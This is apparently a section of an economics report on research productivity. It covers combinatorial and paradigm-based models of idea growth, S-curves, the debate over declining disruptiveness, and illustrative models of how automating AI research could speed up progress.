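Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, modelled research on the way an agricultural station cross-pollinates plant varieties. A hundred varieties make 4,950 possible pairs. If every pair gave a usable new variety, the resulting 5,050 varieties would make over 12 million pairs. The number of possible ideas soon exceeds what researchers could examine. Weitzman concludes that growth is limited by our ability to turn potential ideas into usable ones, not by the supply of potential ideas.

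The growing number of possible pairs of ideas would remove fishing out in its simplest form, but it doesn't settle the value of r. Suppose each researcher can process a fixed number of candidates a year and a fixed share of them succeed. The number of ideas then rises in proportion to cumulative research, so r is 1 if A is the number of ideas. If A is efficiency instead, r is lower if later successes matter less than earlier ones, and counting pairs doesn't rule that out.

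Jones brought the two approaches together by making each combination a draw from a distribution. With K ingredients, each of which a recipe can include or leave out, there are N = 2^K recipes. (In Jones's own notation the letters are the other way round.) Draw the quality of each recipe from the exponential distribution, where the best of N draws is about ln N. Then

A ≈ ln(2^K) = K ln 2

The quality of the best recipe grows in proportion to the number of ingredients, so each doubling of the ingredients doubles A. Ten ingredients make 1,024 recipes, with a best quality of about 6.9. Twenty make about a million, with a best of 13.9, and forty make about a trillion, with a best of 27.7. The best quality still grows only with the logarithm of the number of recipes, which made returns diminish in the simple search, but here the number of recipes grows exponentially with the number of ingredients,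 which cancels the logarithm.

To get r, we need the cost of adding ingredients. Jones assumes a law like the one for efficiency, dK/dt = a I^λ K^ψ, where ψ measures whether earlier ingredients make it easier or harder to add new ones. For tails that fall off as e^(−x^k), A grows as K^(1/k). Substituting gives

(1/A)(dA/dt) = (constant) × A^(−k(1−ψ)) I^λ

This again has the form of the Jones law, with fishing-out exponent k(1 − ψ), so r = λ/(k(1 − ψ)). If each researcher adds ingredients at a constant rate (λ = 1 and ψ = 0), r is 1 for an exponential tail (k = 1) and 0.5 for a normal distribution, whose tail behaves like k = 2.

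This derivation is attractive because many ordinary distributions, including the exponential, normal, gamma and logistic, produce a constant r. Not every distribution does. With lognormal quality, combinatorial growth is too powerful and the local return rises without limit. With the Gompertz distribution, which has an extremely thin tail, the local return keeps falling. Jones shows that r is constant exactly when the percentage fall in S(x) for a 1% rise in x grows as a power of x.

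A new paradigm matters less here than in the search model. Jones deliberately keeps a single fixed distribution. He argues that it already explains why the smartphone came after the telephone and the semiconductor, since those had to exist before anyone could combine them. A paradigm is then one or more new ingredients. If the distribution has an exponential tail and a new method brings ten usable ingredients to a field that has forty, A rises by 25%. Progress then continues with the same r as before, though the field now needs fifty more ingredients for its next doubling instead of forty.

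### Can researchers keep up with the recipes?

The constant r in Jones's derivation depends entirely on researchers being able to absorb a new ingredient with roughly the same effort however many recipes it creates, and this is the derivation's weak point. In a field with forty ingredients, the next one adds about a trillion recipes. If researchers had to test every recipe, and each test took a fixed amount of effort, every new ingredient would take twice as much effort as the last. Total effort would then be proportional to N rather than to K, and the local return would again fall as 1/ln N.

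Jones replies that researchers can throw out most recipes at a glance, as in the economist George Akerlof's remark that most combinations are like "chicken ice cream", and that chess grandmasters find strong moves without examining billions of positions. Also, in the model the number of record-setting recipes grows only in proportion to the number of researchers, so each researcher would have a constant number to study closely. He also notes that research teams have been getting larger and that patents combine more technologies than they used to. Perhaps larger teams are needed to judge more complicated recipes, which would make ψ negative and lower r.

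I don't think the second reply is very convincing by itself. The hard part is knowing which recipes to study closely, and the grandmaster's intuition comes from a game whose rules never change.

The recipes are also not independent. A neural network with one extra component usually performs much like the network without it, so a new ingredient adds far fewer than 2^K independent draws. Jones leaves this case for future work but expects the results to hold if the correlation between recipes falls quickly as they become less similar.

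Better tools for judging recipes would have different effects in the two theories. In the Pareto search, a tool that lets each researcher try ten times as many candidates raises θ tenfold and doesn't change r. In a combinatorial search where every test takes a fixed amount of effort, a tool that cuts that effort by a factor of a million lets researchers search about twenty more ingredients, because 2^20 is about a million. After that, the number of recipes again outgrows researchers' capacity to test them. The tool would hold r steady only if it kept improving as fast as the recipes multiplied, and whether automated researchers would be such a tool is a separate question.

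In 2019, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl modelled AI as an aid to searching combinations and faced the opposite problem, explosive growth. If 1% more possible combinations always produced a fixed percentage more ideas, each new ingredient would multiply the output of ideas by a constant factor, because it doubles the combinations. According to Jones, they prevented this by assuming that the percentage declines to zero, so steady growth again depends on what the modeller assumes.

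### Filling in a paradigm

In the economist Ola Olsson's *Knowledge as a Set in Idea Space* (2000), a paradigm has a definite boundary. Each idea is a point in a space, and researchers combine existing ideas to create new ones that lie between them. Three ideas at the corners of a triangle can generate everything inside the triangle and nothing outside it. In Jones's model a new recipe can be better than any before it, but in Olsson's, ordinary research only fills gaps, and it runs out of opportunities when none remain. A paradigm shift adds ideas outside the boundary, which creates new gaps to fill.

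Olsson and Frey (2001) add that researchers may stop well before the triangle is full. Combining distant ideas costs more and earns less than combining close ones, and society will not accept some ideas at all.

Olsson (2001), in *Why Does Technology Advance in Cycles?*, argues that small improvements are the better investment while they last. As they run out, profits fall, and the risky, expensive breakthroughs behind paradigm shifts become worth attempting. He reports some empirical support for a link between poor economic growth and intense effort on breakthroughs, though the link could have other causes. Olsson (2005), in *Technological Opportunity and Growth*, treats opportunity as a resource that research exhausts in the short run and can renew in the long run. In his account, a larger research workforce has an ambiguous effect on short-run growth but brings more frequent paradigm shifts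 in the long run.

This may explain how r could stay steady over a long period even though it falls within every paradigm. More researchers exhaust a paradigm sooner but also replace it sooner. For the average to stay constant, however, new paradigms would have to allow as much improvement, relative to the level already reached, as the old ones did, and would have to require a predictable amount of extra effort. If the most accessible paradigms come first, paradigms themselves are subject to fishing out, and the question becomes whether returns to finding new paradigms are constant.

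### Patents and drugs as tests

Patents offer one way to distinguish the Pareto search from the combinatorial one. In Kortum's model, a steadily growing research effort produces a constant flow of patents, each a sizable percentage improvement. In Jones's model, the typical patent is a small improvement, and the number of patents grows with the number of researchers.

When Kortum wrote, the annual number of patents granted to American inventors appeared constant, at about 40,000 in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985. By 2019 it was 186,000, or 390,000 including foreign inventors, and Jones calculates that in Kortum's model this rise should have increased economic growth eightfold. Changes in patent law explain some of the rise in patents, but Jones finds that patenting also grew in 121 of 129 technology classes between 1950 and 1990, before much of the legal change took effect. The number of breakthrough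 patents rose more than 20-fold over the twentieth century.

Jones's model isn't a close fit either. Breakthrough patents stayed roughly flat from 1950 to 1980 while research effort kept growing, then rose about eightfold by 2002. His model also implies that productivity differences between products, and the best producer's lead over the second best, should shrink over time. Real markets don't show this pattern, and Kortum's model fits them better. Jones reasonably treats this mismatch as a reason to look for a new theory of why firms differ, but it is also evidence against thin tails.

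The drug industry allows a more direct look at ingredients. Teng (2025), in *Innovation through Recombination*, split patented anti-allergy drugs into functional groups, the small clusters of atoms that determine how a molecule behaves. Of the new drugs from 1990 to 2010, 79% recombined groups that earlier drugs had used, and 13% introduced a new group. Over time, new groups became rarer and recombination more common. When Teng removed recombination from a growth model fitted to these data, growth fell by 80% in the short run and to zero in the long run.

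That last result comes from the model, which assumes that new groups become harder to find. The counts are more persuasive, and they support the idea that old ingredients keep a field going. But they measure how many drugs chemists patented, not how much better the drugs became, so we can't estimate r from them.

To estimate the shape of the tail, we would need to know the quality of failed ideas as well as successful ones, because the shape depends on how often attempts reach each level of quality. Research laboratories rarely publish ideas that didn't work. The test log for the chess engine Stockfish includes failures, so chess is better suited to estimating the tail than drug research or the economy as a whole.

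## Technological paradigms and S-curves before AI

In the search models, a new method speeds up progress for a while and then the gain fades. Historians and management writers have described a similar pattern, mostly in words and hand-drawn graphs. They usually describe a method that improves slowly while people are learning how it works, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears its limits. By then somebody has often started on a different method, which begins its own curve.

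### From scientific revolutions to S-curves

The word "paradigm" in this sense comes from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he argued that scientists spend most of their time on "normal science", solving puzzles with methods and assumptions that their field shares. When enough important puzzles resist solution, researchers start to lose confidence in the shared approach, and a rival can win them over. Kuhn thought a new paradigm usually has few successes at first, so its early supporters are betting on its promise. He made no claim about growth rates, and he doubted that supporters of the old and new paradigms could agree on a measure of progress.

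In *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories* (1982), the economist Giovanni Dosi applied the idea to engineering. A technological paradigm is a standard way of solving a class of problems, using particular scientific principles and materials. A trajectory is the path of ordinary, continuous improvement within a paradigm, such as fitting more components onto a semiconductor chip. Breaks in that progress come from new paradigms. Dosi argued that market demand alone can't explain why a new paradigm appears, though it helps determine which one survives.

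Richard Foster, a McKinsey consultant, popularised the S-curve in *Innovation: The Attacker's Advantage* (1986). One of his examples was the cord inside car tyres, where manufacturers moved from cotton to rayon, nylon and then polyester. Foster's horizontal axis was the effort put into a method, not time, so his curve has direct implications for r. Suppose that after N units of cumulative research a method's performance is

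A = 100/(1 + e^(−(N−10)/2))

The ceiling is 100, and the method gets halfway there at N = 10. Differentiating gives a local return of (N/2)(1 − A/100).

| Cumulative research (N) | Performance (A) | Local return |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.7 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 50 | 2.5 |
| 14 | 88 | 0.83 |
| 20 | 99.3 | 0.07 |

For a method that follows this curve, r depends on N. Someone who measured returns around N = 10 would expect self-sustaining acceleration, while someone who measured them at N = 20 would think the field was finished.

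In the first of two articles from his 1992 study of disk drives, Clayton Christensen found that firms reached different limits with the same component. IBM moved early to a new kind of head for reading and writing data, while Fujitsu and Hitachi kept improving the older ferrite heads well past the point where IBM had given up on them. A curve of performance against time can therefore flatten because researchers have stopped working on a technology, even if many improvements remain.

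In the second article, *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S‐Curve. Part II* (1992), Christensen argued that newcomers gained their advantage from new architectures, or ways of putting components together, rather than from new components. Smaller disk drives held less data, so they looked worse on a graph of capacity, but makers of smaller computers bought them because they needed a drive that would fit. Capacity then improved until the small drives were good enough for buyers of larger machines too. The familiar drawing of one S-curve crossing another is misleading in such cases, because the new product first wins on a measure that the graph leaves out.

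### How S-curves add up to a steady trend

Suppose a new method arrives in a field every five years and eventually contributes five doublings of efficiency. Each method's contribution follows the same S-curve, taking about nine years to go from 10% to 90% of its total. Gains from different methods add up in doublings, which assumes that each new method keeps the earlier gains. The table shows the rate of progress, in doublings a year, as the main source of gains shifts from a method that peaks in year 10 to one that peaks in year 15.

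| Year | Method peaking in year 10 | Method peaking in year 15 | All other methods | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 1.01 |
| 11 | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| 12 | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.99 |
| 13 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.13 | 0.99 |
| 14 | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| 15 | 0.18 | 0.62 | 0.21 | 1.01 |

The individual methods speed up and slow down by large factors, but the total stays within about 1% of one doubling a year because the old method slows just as the new one gets going, and the two changes nearly cancel. The newer method takes over halfway through year 12, but nobody could find that date from the total, since real measurements of efficiency have errors much larger than 1%.

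How well they cancel depends on how much the curves overlap. If each method ran its course twice as fast but new ones still arrived every five years, the total's growth would swing between 0.71 and 1.32 doublings a year, and an observer with good annual data could probably date the switches between methods. The steady trend also depends on the example's assumption of equal gains at equal intervals, which real technologies need not follow. If new methods arrived further and further apart, the total would grow more slowly even if every curve kept its shape.

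The steady total also gives little warning when the supply of new methods ends. If the method peaking in year 10 were the last, progress that year would be 0.82 doublings instead of 1.01, a shortfall that people could easily mistake for a bad year. Progress would fall to 0.19 doublings in year 15 and about 0.02 in year 20.

### Do real technologies follow the curves?

In *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (2005), the marketing researchers Sood and Tellis examined 14 technologies in four markets. They found that performance mostly moved in steps, with long flat periods followed by sharp improvements, rather than along a single S-curve. Rival technologies crossed several times or never, whereas the standard account predicts that a new technology starts below the old one, crosses it once and ends above it. Gas-discharge lamps, for example, stagnated for many years and fell behind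 arc-discharge lamps, until a large improvement after almost 20 years put them ahead again.

The lamp data show that a flat stretch need not mean exhaustion. An estimate of r from the stagnant years would have been close to zero and would have failed to predict what came next. Some of the steps, however, come from how people measure performance. The record for the best product on sale changes only when someone releases a better one, so it moves in jumps even if laboratories are improving steadily. *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) turned the pattern into a forecasting model called Step And Wait and compared it with several established rules, including Moore's law.

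Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee got a much smoother picture in 2006 by tracking functions instead of devices. They divided information technology into storing, transporting and transforming information, and built a record of more than 100 years for each. Storage, for instance, went from punched cards to magnetic tape and disks. They found generally continuous progress in all three functions, whichever device was dominant at the time. Magee (2007) explained in slides that such metrics deliberately include every technical improvement, large or small, at every level of a technology.

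The two studies are compatible, because progress looks smoother when the technology is defined more broadly. A single kind of lamp can stall for 20 years while lighting as a whole keeps improving. But a line that looks straight over a century on a logarithmic graph can still include decades in which the growth rate doubled or halved, and a change of that size matters for r.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress*, tested trends by forecasting. They collected cost records for 66 technologies and kept the 53 that had improved significantly. For each one they pretended to stand at some past date, measured the average change in the logarithm of cost over the previous five years, and extended that trend up to 20 years ahead. This gave them 6,391 forecasts to check. In their basic model, costs follow a trend plus a random shock each year, and the shocks accumulate.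 If the yearly shocks have standard deviation K, a forecast τ years ahead based on m past changes has an error variance of

K²(τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from future shocks, and the second comes from error in measuring the trend. With K = 0.10, a ten-year forecast based on five past changes has a typical error of a factor of 1.7, which falls to 1.5 with sixteen past changes. Actual squared errors were about twice what this formula predicts, because good years tend to follow good years. Once Farmer and Lafond allowed for this, the model matched the growth of the errors well.

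Two of their results suggest that trends are fairly stable. Longer windows of past data gave better forecasts, up to the 16 years they tested in the main analysis. If growth rates had often changed permanently, old data would have been misleading and shorter windows would have done better. They also say that breaks in trend occurred but were not large or common enough to undermine the forecasts. At horizons beyond 11 years, there was some evidence that progress was slower than predicted, though the data there are thin.

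These results are a limited guide to AI progress. The sample favours steady trends because it excludes 13 technologies, such as nuclear power, that had not clearly improved. Of the remaining 53, 39 are chemicals, most with fewer than 20 years of data. The model also treats a new method as one more shock, without distinguishing a one-time gain from a lasting change in pace. For example, the cost of DNA sequencing, by far the noisiest series, fell abruptly around 2008 when laboratories moved to a new generation of machines.

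More importantly, Farmer and Lafond forecast cost against time, with no measure of research effort. A steady rate of improvement is compatible with any value of r. Moore's law held for decades, but only because chip makers increased their research enormously. A follow-up, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress* (2017), replaced time with cumulative production, which should predict cost better if people learn by making things. The forecasts improved only slightly. Production tends to grow exponentially, so time and cumulative production usually rise together and their effects are hard to separate. Erdil and colleagues had the same difficulty with research effort in the American data.

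### Have large shifts become rarer?

In the five-year example, new methods never stop coming. Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* in 2023 that science and technology had become less disruptive, which might mean that the supply is drying up. They analysed 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents using the CD index, which measures whether later authors who cite a work also cite the works it built on. Over the five years after a paper appears, let F be the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, B the number that cite both, and R the number that cite only its references. Then

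CD = (F − B)/(F + B + R)

If 30 later papers cite only the new paper, 10 cite both it and its references, and 60 cite only its references, the index is 0.2. A score of 1 means the new work completely displaced its predecessors, and −1 means everyone who cited it also cited them. *The decline of disruptive science and technology* (2021), an earlier draft of the study, reports that the average for papers fell by 92% to 100% between 1945 and 2010, depending on the field.

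Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, pointed to works that the databases list as having no references. For these works, B and R are both zero, so a single citation gives them the maximum score of 1. Such entries were more common in older records. When the team excluded them, the decline for papers disappeared and the decline for patents shrank. They also checked the original documents for 100 of these papers and 100 of these patents, and found that 93 papers and 98 patents did cite earlier work. They concluded that much of the apparent decline came from improved record keeping. The problem was hard to notice because a bug in the plotting software had left the works with a score of 1 out of the original graphs.

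Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) replied in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*. Using the critics' own data and exclusions, they found that the average paper still dropped by 15.5 percentile points in disruptiveness between 1945 and 2010. When they ran the critics' regression on the original study's data, the index for papers fell by 0.082, close to the gap between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one. They also criticized the critics' database, a fifth of which was editorials, reviews, books and other non-research items, including works by Dr. Seuss. Of the 100 papers that Holst and colleagues had checked, 48 were also in the original study's database. That database had the correct references for 45 of the 48.

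That answer is fairly good for papers but weaker for patents, because Holst and colleagues took their patent sample from the same source as the original study. Both sides agree that some decline in patents remains after the correction. Park and colleagues stress that the decline is statistically significant, but with millions of papers even a tiny change would be, so the size of the decline is better evidence. *Nature* published both sides on 12 August 2026, according to INSEAD, Park's business school. The critics had softened their claim by then, as the title of Park, Leahey and Funk's *Reply to: Dataset Artefacts Can Partially Drive the Measured Decline in Disruption* (2026) shows.

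*Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies of the question, and a large majority report a decline. Some of these don't use citations, such as studies of how much new cars and mobile phones differ from earlier models. The list is not independent evidence, because Park, Leahey and Funk co-wrote the paper and found most of the studies by searching for work that cited four articles, two of which Funk had co-written. Its evidence on AI is mixed. One study found that AI research became more disruptive after 2014, and another found that AI patents became less disruptive over the past two decades.

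Even if the decline is real, it may not lower r. One study on the list found that the share of papers with a positive score fell from nearly 50% in 1965 to under 20% by 2020, while the number of highly disruptive papers a year stayed about the same. In the five-year example, too, new methods arrive at a constant rate however many researchers there are. If research effort grows steadily, large shifts become rarer per researcher, but efficiency keeps doubling every year, so the ratio of efficiency growth to effort growth stays constant. For r to fall, new methods would have to come less often or achieve less. The CD index doesn't measure either, because a paper can score highly without starting a paradigm.

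### Estimates across many methods and within one

Suppose research effort in the five-year example grows by 50% a year. Efficiency doubles every year, so the ratio estimate from a long record (efficiency growth divided by effort growth) is 1.71. Suppose again that the method peaking in year 10 is the last. A forecaster in year 10 using the previous 20 years of data would still get 1.67, but the ratio would be 0.85 over the next five years and 0.13 over the five after that.

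The figure of 1.67 is an average over several methods, so it is a good forecast only if new methods keep arriving as they did. The later figures would be right if no new method came, but far too low if one did. The long record also can't show how much of the 1.67 came from switching methods, which depends on how a new method changes the law of motion.

Records of AI progress are short compared with these histories. The efficiency series that matters most in Tadepalli's estimate covers only 19 months. A period that short can lie within a single method, when returns may be falling, or it can include one switch between methods, which could be mistaken for the normal pace.

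## Four ways a new paradigm can enter the equation

Because difficulty in the Jones law depends on A alone, the law needs another term to represent a change of paradigm. Let a be the efficiency at which the current paradigm's improvements begin, and write the growth rate of efficiency as

g = θ (A/a)^(−β) I^λ

The ratio A/a measures how far researchers have come within the paradigm. When it is near 1, the easy improvements are still available. If efficiency has risen a hundredfold and β is 1, the same effort produces growth a hundred times slower than at the start.

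Nobody observes a directly. It enters the law only through the product θa^β, so a rise in a has the same effect as a rise in θ. With β = 1, doubling a is equivalent to making every researcher twice as productive. Since r does not depend on θ, it does not depend on a either.

Two results follow from this form of the law. If a new method multiplies a by one factor and A by another, the growth rate changes at once by

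(factor on a / factor on A)^β

If effort then keeps growing at a steady rate g_I, growth returns to r × g_I, and efficiency settles on a path proportional to a. In the long run, a new method's effect on a therefore matters more than its immediate efficiency gain.

### Level jumps and resets

A level jump is a one-time gain in efficiency that doesn't change the pool of improvements, so A rises and a stays the same. Suppose λ and β are both 1, so r is 1, and effort and efficiency have both been growing steadily at 0.5 a year. (Rates in this section are logarithmic, so 0.5 a year means multiplying by about 1.65.) A new trick then cuts the computing power needed tenfold. Because A/a is now ten times higher, efficiency growth falls to 0.05 a year and recovers only as effort continues to rise.

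In a reset, a rises but A does not. If a rises tenfold in the same field, growth jumps from 0.5 to 5 a year and then decays back. The table shows both fields over time and compares their efficiency with what it would have been without the new method.

| Years after the change | Growth after level jump | Efficiency against no change | Growth after reset | Efficiency against no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
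| 0 | 0.05 | 10× | 5.0 | 1× |
| 1 | 0.08 | 6.5× | 1.1 | 4.5× |
| 2 | 0.12 | 4.3× | 0.75 | 6.7× |
| 5 | 0.29 | 1.7× | 0.54 | 9.3× |
| 10 | 0.47 | 1.1× | 0.50 | 9.9× |

The level jump makes almost no difference after ten years. With β = 1, the absolute gain in A each year depends only on effort, so the jump adds a fixed amount to a total that keeps growing. After the early tenfold gain, each further percentage gain is as hard as it normally is at a level ten times higher.

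This may be too harsh on some one-time gains. If a tenfold saving multiplies with every later improvement, a rises tenfold with A, growth doesn't change, and the field keeps its tenfold lead permanently. Tadepalli's examples of easy gains that AI researchers have already used up are removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from. Whether such a gain changes a depends on whether it makes later improvements harder to find, and we can't infer that from the size of the gain.

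Both changes distort the ratio estimate, even though r stays at 1 throughout. Over the five years after the reset, the estimate is 1.9. Over the five years after the level jump, it is 1.2 if the record includes the jump and 0.3 if the record starts the day after.

A pure reset brings no immediate gain, as is true of many inventions. In *Technological opportunity, long-run growth, and convergence* (Growiec and Schumacher 2012), radical innovations have no direct effect on productivity and only add to the stock of opportunities, which incremental innovations then use up. An earlier version (Growiec and Schumacher 2007) gives the camera as an example. Joseph Niépce's first camera needed eight hours to take a picture, and by 1851 small improvements had cut the exposure to two or three seconds.

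The immediate leap in growth is less realistic. In *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap*, a model of growth through broadly useful technologies such as steam and electricity, each new technology comes into use only after people have invested in the things that go with it. Productivity grows slowly or even falls in the first phase of each cycle and grows quickly only in the second. An observer in the first phase could easily conclude that the field was running out of ideas.

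### Changed exponents

A new paradigm can also change β or λ, which changes r. It might lower β if the new method has more independent parts to improve, so that progress on one doesn't use up the room for progress on the others. Or it might let separate teams work without duplicating one another's work, which would raise λ.

A lower β and a reset look alike at first because both raise the growth rate at the switch. The field above has r = 1 and growth of 0.5 a year. If the switch comes when efficiency is four times its starting point (A/a = 4), a reset that doubles a also doubles growth, to 1.0 a year. Lowering β from 1 to 0.5 instead raises the difficulty term (A/a)^(−β) from 1/4 to 1/2, which also doubles growth to 1.0.

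What happens next does separate them. Immediately after the switch, the law gives

(dg/dt)/g = λ g_I − β g

With the reset, the right-hand side is 0.5 − 1.0 = −0.5, so growth starts falling quickly. With the lower β, it is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so growth stays at 1.0. After one year, growth is 0.72 in the reset field and 1.0 in the other, but efficiency has risen 2.3-fold and 2.7-fold, a small gap for this kind of measurement. After two years, the growth rates are 0.61 and 1.0. Epoch AI's interval for language models corresponds to growth rates of about 0.6 to 1.7 a year, which includes both.

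Automated research would keep growth constant in the reset field, where r is still 1, but progress would accelerate in the field with the lower β, where r is now 2. Forecasters would want to know which case they are in during the first year or two after a new method appears, but they can't tell from the data that early.

A change in λ is harder still to detect. While effort grows smoothly, a higher λ can look like a larger a.

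A new paradigm can also make the exponents worse. It might start with a full pool of easy improvements but a higher β than the paradigm it replaced. Growth would jump at first, as in any reset, and later fall below the old rate. It would be a mistake to take the jump as proof of better returns, because the higher β makes returns worse.

### A raised ceiling

With a constant β, progress within a paradigm gets harder at the same rate forever. But S-curves flatten because progress gets harder at an increasing rate as a method nears its limit. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) builds such a limit into a model of AI systems that help develop their successors.

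Burtsev measures capability with a quantity x that rises by ln 2 when the cost of every task in a fixed set halves, so x plays roughly the part of ln A. Without help from AI, the speed of progress is proportional to

(1 − x/X)^b

where X is the limit of the current paradigm. (Burtsev writes β for the exponent b, but it is not the fishing-out exponent.) The hardening rate σ is the percentage by which research productivity falls when efficiency rises by 1%. In the Jones law it is just β. Here it is

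σ = b/(X − x)

With X = 1 and b = 2, σ is 2 at x = 0, 4 at x = 0.5 and 20 at x = 0.9. The local fishing-out exponent keeps rising as the paradigm fills up.

AI feedback pulls the other way. Let G be the percentage by which a 1% gain in efficiency would raise research productivity if all of its benefit reached the next generation of systems, and let χ be the share that gets through testing, review and deployment. Burtsev's threshold number is

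R = χG/σ

When R is above 1, a small gain in capability produces a larger one in the next round of development, and when it is below 1, the gains die away. R is closely related to r. If AI systems do all the research and effort is proportional to A, then G is λ. If χ is also 1 and σ is fixed at β, then R is λ/β.

In Burtsev's simulations, χ starts at one half and rises toward 1, and improvements take half a year to feed back into research. Burtsev labels a capability of 0.5 AGI (human-level AI) and 0.8 ASI (far superhuman AI). Going from AGI to ASI takes 72 years without feedback, 2.7 years with G = 6, and less than half a year with G = 15. R eventually drops below 1 in every run, and Burtsev proves that this must happen near the limit as long as X stays fixed and the feedback stays bounded. With G = 6, for example, amplification ends at about x = 0.67, before ASI.

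These durations are not forecasts. Burtsev set the baseline to match surveys in which experts' AGI estimates centre around 2050, and chose the other parameters to show different kinds of behaviour. No one has directly measured G, χ or b.

A major advance can change X. Suppose a field has reached x = 0.9 with X = 1 and G = 6. Then χ is almost 1 and R is 0.3, so improvements fade. If a new architecture raises X to 1.5, σ falls from 20 to 3.3 and R jumps to 1.8. Improvements then amplify until x reaches about 1.17. Even before any feedback, the new architecture makes research 16 times as productive. Burtsev notes that a field could go through several such episodes, separated by periods in which the opportunities run out.

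Raising the ceiling thus combines a reset with a temporary change in exponent. In the Jones law, a single reset temporarily speeds up a field with r = 0.8, but r stays at 0.8 and automated progress still fades afterward. Raising X also increases the local value of r, possibly past 1, before r falls again.

In Burtsev's model, the modeller chooses when X changes. Whether researchers can change X by working harder is a separate question, and the answer determines the forecast.

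### The same history with two futures

The following example is this report's own, and its numbers are invented. Suppose research effort grows at 0.5 a year and the within-paradigm r is 0.8. New paradigms keep arriving and raise a by an average of 0.3 a year, which is what one tenfold reset every 7.7 years would do. Growth is steady when the difficulty that research adds matches the relief from new paradigms and extra effort:

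g_A = g_a + r × g_I = 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.7

The ratio estimate is 0.7/0.5 = 1.4. This would be unremarkable, since *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. But no paradigm in the example has returns above 0.8, and the other 0.6 comes from changing paradigms.

Now let AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so that effort is proportional to A. On the day they take over, they supply exactly as much effort as people did, and growth is still 0.7. Substituting into the law gives

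(dg/dt)/g = β(g_a − (1 − r) g)

If paradigms arrive by the calendar, g_a stays at 0.3 whatever the AI systems do. The right-hand side is zero when

g = 0.3/(1 − 0.8) = 1.5

Growth rises toward 1.5 a year and levels off. Efficiency then multiplies about 4.5-fold every year instead of twofold. This is a large speed-up but never an explosion, because research within each paradigm still runs into diminishing returns, and the feedback loop only multiplies by five the steady rate at which new paradigms offset them.

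If the arrival of paradigms scales with effort, the past figures imply that a rises by 0.6% for every 1% of extra effort, since 0.3/0.5 is 0.6. This adds to the returns within the paradigm, so the effective r is 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4, and the equation becomes

(dg/dt)/g = 0.4 β g

Now the faster growth is, the faster it accelerates. With β = 1, the first doubling of efficiency takes about ten months and each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into 3.6 years.

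Paradigms might also depend on something else that was growing at the time. They could depend on the efficiency already reached, if each new method builds on earlier ones. The past figures would then imply that a rises by 0.43% for every 1% rise in A. They could also depend on computing power. Chan and colleagues point out that some software improvements, such as the transformer, help only at scale, so data from years when computing power grew rapidly would overstate r for a period when the chips are fixed. In the example, a would stop growing once the chips were fixed.

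The table gives the growth rate after automation in all four versions, with β = 1. Each version starts from 0.7 and has the same past.

| What new paradigms depend on | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power, now fixed | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.49 | fades toward 0 |
| The calendar | 0.81 | 0.92 | 1.02 | settles at 1.5 |
| Efficiency already reached | 0.83 | 1.03 | 1.35 | infinite after 6.3 years |
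| Research effort | 0.97 | 1.59 | 4.38 | infinite after 3.6 years |

A ratio estimate of 1.4 isn't enough for a forecaster to choose between these rows. A forecaster who looked only at the quiet years late in a paradigm would have measured about 0.8 and predicted the top row. Even after automation, the calendar and efficiency rows stay close for the first two years.

Acceleration doesn't require all new paradigms to respond to effort. In this example, it is enough if a third of the growth in a does, because the part that responds then adds 0.2 to the within-paradigm 0.8 and brings the effective r to exactly 1. With a sixth, growth settles at 2.5 a year. With exactly a third, and the rest still arriving by the calendar, the growth rate itself rises by about 22% a year forever. This is faster than exponential growth, yet it never reaches infinity on any particular date. Ord (2026), in *The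 Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that models of self-improving AI have neglected this kind of growth, because the usual power-law equations jump straight from exponential growth to a vertical asymptote. (Ord uses the letter r for 1 + λ − β, which also has its threshold at 1.)

### How literally to take the infinities

When a model predicts infinity on a certain date, Ord takes this to mean that something the model leaves out must have taken over by then. Chan and colleagues say that r must eventually fall below 1, though nobody knows how much progress is possible first.

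The example leaves out the time an improvement takes to feed back into research. Ord shows that no model can reach a vertical asymptote if each feedback cycle takes a fixed time, however large the improvements are. Burtsev's model has a similar limit. When research is very fast, each development cycle multiplies a small gain by at most R, so with R = 1.4 and a half-year cycle, the gain can at most double in a year.

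Such limits cut the last row of the table short, but they don't make it resemble the calendar row. Ten years of constant growth at 1.5 a year amounts to a factor of about 3 million, and that growth may reach limits of its own.

### What makes paradigms arrive?

Economists have mostly written models in which new paradigms respond to something inside the economy. In Growiec and Schumacher's model, researchers divide their time between incremental and radical work, and radical work becomes easier as knowledge accumulates. More research therefore both uses up opportunities and creates new ones. Growth continues only if accumulated knowledge helps radical work at least as much as open opportunities help incremental work. Otherwise researchers use up opportunities faster than they create them, and growth stops. Growiec and Schumacher also warn that economists who fit a single equation to past effort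 and productivity may be making a systematic error, because that equation leaves out how many opportunities remain open.

Schaefer, Schiess and Wehrli (2014), in *Long-term growth driven by a sequence of general purpose technologies*, model general purpose technologies as arriving at random, with a probability that depends on the stock of applied knowledge. They chose this partly to match the record, in which such technologies have arrived increasingly often throughout human history. This is weak evidence against a fixed schedule, because historians choose the list with hindsight and may remember recent inventions more easily. Population, research effort and knowledge all rose over the same period, so we can't tell from the record which of them determined the rate of arrival.

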